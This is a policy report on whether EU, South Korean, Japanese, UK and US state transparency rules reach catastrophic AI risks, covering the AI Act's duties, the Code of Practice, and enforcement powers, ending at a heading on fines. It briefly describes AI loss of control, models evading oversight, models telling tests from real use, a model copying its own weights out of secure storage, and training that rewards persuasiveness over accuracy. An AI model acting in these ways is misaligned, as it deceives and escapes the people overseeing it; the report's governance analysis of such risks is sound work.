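# Foreign transparency rules and catastrophic AI risk

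## The risks, the rules and the question

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence. Most other governments have no such company at home, but these companies want to sell in their markets, and the governments can set conditions for doing so. The main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its duties for makers of large AI models are mostly documenting, testing and reporting. Rules like these are *transparency rules*, which require a company to find things out and tell someone but mostly leave it free to decide what to build.

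Some researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The decisions that might lead to one concern how a company trains a model, how it uses the model internally, and how much it rushes. A law that applies when a product goes on sale in Paris or Seoul could easily come too late to affect any of these decisions. This report is about whether such laws do come too late.

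### Who builds frontier AI, and where

A *frontier developer*, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The location of AI hardware gives a rough idea of where such companies can operate. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In a comparison with data up to about December 2025, Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

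A *non-frontier jurisdiction* is a state or union, such as the EU, South Korea or Japan, that regulates frontier developers but is not home to the leading ones. The distinction is a matter of degree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 "notable" models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify through citations or historical interest.

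The middle ground is wide enough to include France's best-known lab, Mistral, which is a serious lab but not at the front. In October 2026 it introduced Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Mistral advertised it as well ahead of any American or European model with downloadable weights. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that independent testers ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from four Chinese companies.

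Google DeepMind is harder to classify because its headquarters are in London but its owner is in California. The AI Index counts its models as Google's. The British government has some power that the EU lacks over the people who build these models.

### What a catastrophe would involve

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report written mainly at Chinese research institutes, gives a workable definition of catastrophic risks: they have major consequences that are "widespread and difficult to reverse" and may threaten humanity's long-term survival. Two kinds of catastrophic risk matter most here.

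One risk is *loss of control*, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with the ability to undermine control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem first.

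The other is *mass-casualty misuse*, where a person uses AI to kill many people, for instance by building a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon.

An important difference between the two risks is when they can arise. An outsider can misuse a model only after it has been released or stolen. A model could slip out of control before then if it is running with enough permissions, even on the lab's own servers.

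### Three drivers of the risk

A *risk driver* is a decision or condition that makes a catastrophe more likely. The three that matter for foreign rules are training decisions, internal deployment and the race between labs.

The first example is the decision about **what to reward** in training. In the later stages of training, a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If the score is an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want, the model learns the stand-in. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems got better at persuading the people judging them, but their answers were no more accurate than before. A lab that chooses between rewarding answers that reviewers approve and answers that prove correct is therefore making a safety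 decision, whether or not anyone there thinks of it that way. A model whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions is *misaligned*, and rewarding the wrong thing is one way it can become so.

*Internal deployment* means the use of a model by its own developer, whether or not the developer ever releases it. The decision to watch is whether to let an unreleased model run research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) opens by predicting that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain how this differs from ordinary product use. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot would not have. Labs want to go further.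 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher. A misaligned system of this kind would be helping to build its own successor.

Competition between labs is another driver of risk. Suppose a lab has finished a model, its safety tests were ambiguous, and another month of testing would probably settle the matter, but a competitor is about to launch. The lab has to decide whether to release first. Bengio and colleagues note that competition can push companies to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Competition also strengthens the other two drivers, since a lab in a hurry has reason to reward whatever is easiest to measure and to put its newest model to work on research early.

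### How a foreign state gets a grip

The EU can decide what a company must do to sell in Europe, but it cannot send inspectors into an office in San Francisco on its own authority. The company can comply only in Europe, comply everywhere, or leave the European market.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) identified what affects that choice in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. A large market makes leaving expensive, as does demand that holds up when compliance raises prices or makes the product slightly worse. Whether the company then applies the European standard worldwide depends on the cost of maintaining two versions, which is high if the versions have to diverge early in development. They studied a draft of the Act that did not yet have specific duties for general-purpose models, and concluded that a worldwide effect was likely for some parts of the law and not others.

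Their logic applies unevenly to frontier models. Training one is very expensive, so a lab has a strong reason to train once and sell the result everywhere. A European rule that changed the training would therefore change the model Americans get too. A rule about documents has much less effect outside Europe, because a lab can send a file to Brussels and otherwise carry on as before. Labs can also easily set different release dates for different regions. No rule can cost a company more than the European market is worth to it, because the company would leave that market instead.

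Under the AI Act, most duties on model providers begin when a model is *placed on the market*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The same article excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's *General FAQ* on these models interprets placing on the market fairly broadly. In its reading, the term covers selling access online, and can cover internal use that is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. The FAQ is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

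*Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (roughly, single sums on non-whole numbers). Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 of these operations carries "systemic risk", and the heaviest duties apply to it. Compute is attractive as a measure because a lab can estimate it before the model exists. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or learning that it will. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

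Duties vary widely in strength. The table sorts them from weakest to strongest, using the example of a model that might help a novice build a biological weapon.

| Duty | What the lab must do | What the lab still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Hand over or publish what it knows about the danger | Whether to go looking for the danger, and what to do about it |
| Evaluate | Test for the danger and record the results | What to do about a bad result |
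| Meet conditions before release | Keep the model off the market until its safeguards pass | How to train the model and use it in-house |
| Stop | Halt training, internal use or sale | Nothing, as far as the order extends |

Transparency rules belong in the top two rows, as does incident reporting, which is disclosure after something has gone wrong. The AI Act's duties on systemic-risk models also fit mostly in those rows, though its added duty to mitigate risks comes closer to the third. A rule's strength is separate from its timing. An order to withdraw a product is powerful, but if the danger arose inside the lab a year earlier, a modest duty to report at that point might have been more useful.

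### The doubt and the reply

The doubt is mainly about timing. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have inherited product law's assumptions that development ends before deployment begins, that the risk comes from customers' use, and that duties should start at market entry. Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly. By the time a model reaches the market, the lab has long since chosen what to reward in training, and may have used the model internally for months. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its release. A lab could also keep its best model in-house permanently, leaving a foreign regulator with no sale to block. Kwon and Casper observe that regulators of nuclear power and pharmaceuticals can see what is happening well before the public is exposed.

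On this view, the race makes things worse, because a European filing requirement does not slow a rival that does not sell in Europe or change the reward for arriving first. The filings might also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment. A developer that honestly reported everything it knew might therefore still give the regulator wrong information.

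This argument is strong for loss of control but noticeably weaker for misuse. Release is often the step that gives outsiders access to a dangerous model, so a rule that applies at release may come in time.

The first reply is that a foreign disclosure rule could be useful even if the foreign state never uses the information, provided that it reaches somebody who can. A regulator in Brussels may be unable to stop a training run in California. The American government, the lab's investors and its own staff are better placed to do so, but they can't act on what they don't know, and at present they know little. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are also the least transparent, and the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

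Second, the duties start earlier than the doubt implies. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that providers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate risks across the model's "entire" lifecycle, including development before market entry. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A lab that knows it will have to explain its training choices later has a reason to make choices it can explain. The safeguards that companies added in 2025 show that test results can change what a lab does, but those companies acted voluntarily, so the episode does not prove that a foreign law would have made them act.

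Pistillo separates the question of what a lab must do before releasing a model the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that the lab only ever uses internally. Pistillo calls the second question open. The reply is much stronger on the first. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from models headed for the European market and how much comes from models that may never reach it.

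### How to tell whether a rule reaches a driver

Three questions can be put to each driver in turn:

1. Does a legal duty apply to the decision?
2. Does anyone outside the lab learn of the matter in time?
3. Can anyone compel a change?

A rule can satisfy one of these questions and fail the others. A lab might have a duty to assess its reward scheme but keep the assessment private, so the answer to the second question is no. Outsiders might learn of a reckless internal deployment from a whistleblower even though no duty was involved. "In time" means early enough that changing course would still prevent the harm. That may be months before release for a training decision, or within hours for an AI agent with access to the lab's computers. "Anyone" in the third question includes the lab's home government, so a European rule works if the US government acts on a report that the EU required.

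## What the EU, South Korea and others require

The EU has the most detailed rules of any non-frontier jurisdiction. To see how they apply, suppose a lab in California plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and sell access to it in Europe. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

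### Notifying the Commission

At 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the model is just over the EU's threshold, so the law presumes that it carries systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the current wording. This lab calculated the figure at the planning stage, so it already knows that the model will cross the threshold. On a plain reading of Article 52, its two weeks to notify the Commission have started, and the notice is due before training is far along. However, the Act exempts research before market entry, so it is arguable how early the duty applies.

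The lab can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument as too weak, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. A lab whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

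The threshold may change, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes it as under review. If it were raised to 10^26, the example model would no longer be in the class unless the Commission designated it individually.

A notification only has to contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition, so the Commission learns that a large model is coming but little about whether it is dangerous. The public learns even less. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it has to respect trade secrets in doing so.

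All of this applies only if the lab places the model on the EU market, wherever the lab is based. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, thinks the Act could also cover a lab that sells its model only in America, if the buyer builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe, but nobody has confirmed this in practice.

### The duties in the Act itself

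Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models whether or not the models carry systemic risk. Providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, and hand it over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. They must give companies that build the model into their own products separate documentation describing what it can and can't do. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

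The only document Article 53 requires the lab to publish is a summary of its training content, which must follow the AI Office's template. The summary is more useful to writers who suspect that a lab copied their books than to people worried about biological weapons. Developers who release their models openly don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information package for other companies, unless the model carries systemic risk.

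Because the lab is in California, Article 54 also requires it to appoint a representative inside the EU before it sells the model there. The representative checks that the paperwork exists and keeps a copy for ten years. Unusually, a representative who has reason to think the lab is breaking its obligations must quit and immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator a small chance of hearing about problems from someone close to the lab.

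Then come the duties in Article 55, which apply only to systemic-risk models. The lab must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing* (deliberately trying to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it sits on against cyberattack.

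The second duty is the most demanding because it requires a lab to mitigate risks, not just document them. But the article is very short and does not specify how much testing is enough, how many days "undue delay" allows, or whether anyone outside the lab must do any of the testing. The lawmakers left those questions to a code of practice.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and it gives providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

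### The Code of Practice

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with catastrophic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for makers of models that pose systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a lab has obeyed the law. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that they will benefit from increased trust. A lab that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

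A signatory's first document is its safety framework, a company-wide plan for managing systemic risk. For the example model, the lab must approve the framework internally no later than four weeks after the notification and at least two weeks before the launch.

The main part of the framework is a set of *risk tiers*. For each risk, the lab defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached. A biological tier might begin at the point where the model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. The lab describes the safeguards it would need at each level and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest level any of its models has reached. Under the Code, a signatory goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by these criteria.

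The weakness is that each lab writes its own criteria. The lab has to justify them, and the Code requires a safety margin, but there is no common threshold for all labs. Two labs with equally capable models could reach different conclusions while both following their own frameworks.

The lab must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. The lab must also review the framework at least once a year and record any failures to follow it.

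**The four specified risks.** A signatory has to look for systemic risks of many kinds, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Four of them it must always assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or worse.
- *Loss of control*: people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
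- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The compulsory list therefore includes both kinds of catastrophe that matter most here, loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. The text is also fairly thorough about where loss of control might come from, listing misalignment, the ability to evade oversight, and the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources.

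The **Model Report** is the most informative document in the scheme. In it, the lab explains in broad terms how it trained the model and how it has used it, including to develop other models, and describes the safeguards and their limits. The lab also gives the results of every evaluation relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that readers can check its interpretation of the scores. Finally, it must argue in detail that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail.

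The lab also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and reports anything that could change the general risk picture. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to read.

The timing rules are weaker. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, which could mean launch day, and it doesn't have to read or approve the report before the launch. If the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith, the lab can send the full report up to 15 business days after launch, with an interim version in the meantime. The interim version has to include the argument that the risks are acceptable, but not the full evaluation results.

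The lab may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter for an American lab, because the US government is most likely to classify the most alarming findings about weapons.

After launch, the lab must update the report whenever something seriously undermines the report's argument. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, unless nothing has changed or it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

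**Outside evaluators.** Article 55 does not mention outside testers, but the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. To count as independent, evaluators must not depend on the lab financially or operationally, and the lab must not control their conclusions. The lab chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice in the Model Report. It must also give them enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest that 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

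Under one of two exemptions, a lab can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. There must also be no reason to foresee a materially different way of causing harm, and no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could qualify, but a model that advances the frontier shouldn't, because it ought to score higher. However, a lab can compare the new model with any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even though the older model never went through the Code's assessment, provided that the lab knows it well and has no other reason to think it unsafe.

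The second exception applies when a lab can't find qualified testers. The lab must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. This exception is reasonable while qualified testers are scarce, but it also means that the shortage limits how much testing the requirement produces.

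Outside testing continues after release. The lab must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable marketed version, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow its disclosure procedure, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" are again exempt. This may be the most valuable part of the Code for the public, because the findings come from someone other than the company selling the model.

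The Code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for incident reports. Each deadline runs from when the lab becomes aware that its model was involved. The lab must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
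| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The lab must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days afterward.

The second row matters most for loss of control. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm: death, injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property or the environment. Samwald and colleagues added cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage. A signatory would have to report such a breach even if nobody had been hurt yet, but the five-day deadline is still long if the model is already running somewhere else.

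The Code is weaker on near misses. If a lab stops a model halfway through an escape attempt, the Code sets no deadline for reporting the attempt. It might appear later in an updated Model Report, or as part of a pattern in a report about another incident.

### Who gets to see the documents

Most of this paper goes to one office in Brussels, under the Act's confidentiality rules.

| Document | Who receives it | What the public sees |
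|---|---|---|
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Commission | The model's name on a list |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | All of it |
| Safety framework | AI Office, in full | A summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | AI Office, in full apart from national security redactions | A summary, if necessary |
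| Pre-launch reports by outside evaluators | AI Office, with the Model Report | Whatever the evaluators publish, within confidentiality limits |
| Incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nothing |

Under the Code, a lab publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the lab makes the first judgement about what is necessary. It can also remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

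This weakens the argument that foreign disclosure helps by informing people who have more power over the lab than the EU does. The American government, the lab's investors and most of its staff are not on the list of recipients. They would see only a summary, or a published finding by an outside evaluator, unless the AI Office found a lawful way to pass on more. The regulator learns a good deal under these rules, but everyone else depends mostly on what the lab or its evaluators decide to release.

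### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The list has since changed slightly. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Accexible, a small company listed in April, no longer appeared.

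The major signatories did not change. Elon Musk's xAI is still listed as signing only the safety and security chapter. In its announcement, carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI said it "supports AI safety". It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. For catastrophic risk, this partial signature is nearly as good as a full one, since xAI accepted the chapter that deals with it.

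Meta refused to sign the Code, complaining that it would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. In September 2026 the company was still not on the list of signatories. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported that Meta did accept a different European code that summer, on marking AI-generated content, which has nothing to do with systemic risk. Meta's models remain subject to Article 55, so the company must persuade the Commission that it complies by some route of its own, without the Code's deadlines or its rule on outside evaluators as a ready-made standard.

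None of the leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are on the list either. The Code therefore covers most of the frontier American labs but none of their closest foreign competitors, and the Chinese labs that sell in Europe have only the text of the Act to follow.

Signing the EU's GPAI Code doesn't show that a lab changed anything. As enforcement approached, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on OpenAI's account of how its work matches the Code. A company can produce such an account by improving its practices or by describing its old ones in new terms, and outsiders will struggle to tell which it did.

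### Did lobbying weaken the Code?

Two groups that track corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that big model developers had privileged access to the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while civil society groups had much less access, and that this weakened the code.

The reply is that the companies did not write the text. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. But the complaint was about who influenced the drafters, and independent experts can still give ground to the people who lobby them hardest.

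The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, while the final chapter has ten. This drop is weak evidence that the requirements were loosened, because drafters can merge commitments without removing anything. For instance, outside evaluation has no commitment of its own in the final text, but an appendix still requires signatories to do it.

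Under Article 56 of the Act, codes should include key performance indicators (numbers that measure whether a commitment is working) "as appropriate". The chairs had dropped these by the third draft and warned readers not to expect them in the final version. The third draft also had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks. The final chapter instead lists non-retaliation as one of several example indicators of a healthy risk culture, though EU whistleblower law still applies independently of the code.

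However, the finished Code has requirements that no company would have lobbied for, such as the limit on delaying outsiders' publications, and Meta found it too strict to sign. Parts of the text did get softer, and companies had an obvious interest in that. It is harder to establish whether their access caused the changes, since a drafter might also drop a performance indicator because nobody knows how to measure AI safety very well.

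### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the duties in Articles 51 to 55 essentially unchanged. It delayed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or change the compute threshold.

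It did change the standing of codes of practice. Previously, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Parliament and Council removed that power, reasoning that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and a company that follows one is not presumed to have obeyed the law. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, considering the opinion of a board of member states, and companies can rely on a code that passes.

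This rules out one way the Code might have gained more authority over companies like Meta, but another remains. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may write its own common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if a code proves inadequate. The Commission is not using that option at present because it and the member states have judged the Code adequate.

The amendment also expanded the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. This could affect a lab that sells a chatbot built on its own model, but it adds no new testing or reporting requirement for the model itself.

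### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns ordinary uses of AI. It requires labels for generated content and sets extra duties for "high-impact" systems in areas such as healthcare and hiring. One article covers the most powerful systems, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree.

An operator above that line must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's lifecycle, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties broadly resemble Article 55 of the EU's Act, which also refers to the whole lifecycle. South Korea has nothing like the Code's detail on tiers, samples and outside evaluators.

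Foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea if they meet any one of three thresholds: total annual revenue of more than 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), annual revenue from AI services of more than 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million daily users in the country. The large American labs should easily meet at least one of these.

A company can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for violations such as failing to appoint a representative or ignoring an order to correct a violation. A company that neglects the safety assessment can be fined only if the ministry orders it to comply and it disobeys. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would fine anyone. For a frontier lab, $20,000 is negligible compared with the cost of a single training run, so any effect the law has must come from companies' wish to stay on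 good terms with the South Korean government.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no compute threshold, no mandatory safety assessment and no penalties. Businesses have a general duty to cooperate with the government's AI policies. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice. Under this law, a lab that ignored the advice would suffer only embarrassment, though companies in Japan may well take official guidance seriously anyway.

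The United Kingdom has also relied on cooperation. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Instead, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, by agreement with the labs. Britain may therefore get access to a new model before the EU gets a report about it, despite having no frontier AI statute. The labs can withdraw that access at any time.

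### American states

The rules most similar to the EU's are in the United States. They are not foreign to a Californian lab, but they are a useful comparison because they cover the same companies and documents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on its risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

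New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027. It shortens the reporting period to 72 hours.

The main difference from the EU is the audience. A company publishes its Californian framework on its website, where journalists, investors and worried employees can compare it with what the company does. The EU version contains far more, including evaluation results and random samples, but it is read mostly by a single regulator. The two complement each other quite well, because a lab that tells the regulator one thing in confidence and the public another will have a problem if the AI Office notices the discrepancy.

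At the US federal level, companies have made voluntary promises. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts this approach with Europe's.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Main recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations (presumption), or designation | Evaluate, mitigate, report incidents, secure the model | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
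| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations | Assess and mitigate risks, monitor incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | None | Cooperate with government policy | None specified | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Publish framework and risk reports, report incidents | The public and the state emergency office | $1 million per violation |
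| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Publish framework, report incidents | The public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The example model, at 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would trigger the heavier duties only in the EU. The lab could sell it in South Korea without submitting a safety assessment, and release it at home without publishing a risk report under SB 53. The largest training runs probably exceed both thresholds, so the gap matters more for models just behind the most capable ones. Those models can still be dangerous, for example by helping someone cause harm with a pathogen, and as training methods improve, labs can achieve the same capabilities with less compute.

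## How the rules are enforced and what refusal costs

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can talk to a lab, fine it, or take its model off the European market. Suppose that the Californian lab has launched its model in Europe, and the AI Office suspects that the lab played down its model's knowledge of pathogens in the Model Report.

### Asking questions

Enforcement would probably start with a meeting. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Office has held these talks since August 2025, a year before it could compel anyone to act. A lab can decline to take part, since refusing to talk is not grounds for a fine.

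If the talks fail, the Commission can send a request for information. It can ask for the documents that the lab was already required to write, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the lab is complying. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The lab's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the lab remains responsible for any errors.

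A request for information can be simple or binding. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, which uses the same phrase, a company can be fined for answering a simple request misleadingly, but it can be fined for not answering only after the Commission repeats the request as a formal decision. Henning describes a similar sequence under the AI Act in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, with a second request before any fine for not answering. But Article 91 of the Act doesn't make this distinction, and the article on fines covers failure to comply with "a request", so a lab that ignored the first letter would be taking a legal risk.

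### Testing the model

Documents may not show whether a lab complies, especially if the lab wrote them carefully. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office can test a model itself, after consulting a board of member states. The first is that the answers to its requests were insufficient to judge compliance. The second is that it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

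The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission issues a decision that specifies what access it wants and by when. This can include access to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the servers that run it, at every level that the lab's own employees have.

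Employee-level access matters a lot for the pathogen question. The public version of a chatbot will refuse most dangerous requests, so a tester with an ordinary account mainly learns how well the refusals work. With employee-level access, a tester can switch the safeguards off and see what the model would do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed them.

The Commission can also make the lab turn off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the lab could see which questions the testers asked and train the model to do well on them.

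Outside experts can run the tests for the Commission. The Commission has to consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months, when judging their independence. It doesn't have to reject everyone with such a contract. That flexibility is probably useful, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the labs.

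On paper, this is a big improvement on spring 2026, when the Commission had to rely on goodwill. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. But if a lab refuses access, the new power only lets the Commission punish the refusal.

### Changing or withdrawing the model

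If the tests go badly, the Commission can require changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the EU representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's sale in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it.

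The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. On a plain reading, the Commission can order a lab to fix its paperwork straight away, but has to evaluate the model before it can order the lab to fix a dangerous capability. It can fine a lab for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation, but a fine doesn't make the model safer. Oddly, the harshest measure, a recall, doesn't require an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

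The lab can avoid an order by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It needs only an initial finding that the lab has broken the rules. This may be the most useful power against catastrophe, since it could work within days and before a launch. However, Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, so a lab could argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power the Act does not contain.

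The recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page gives labs the protections of the EU's 2019 law on market surveillance. Under that law, authorities must normally give a company at least 10 working days to put its case before they act, but they can skip this in an emergency.

### Fines

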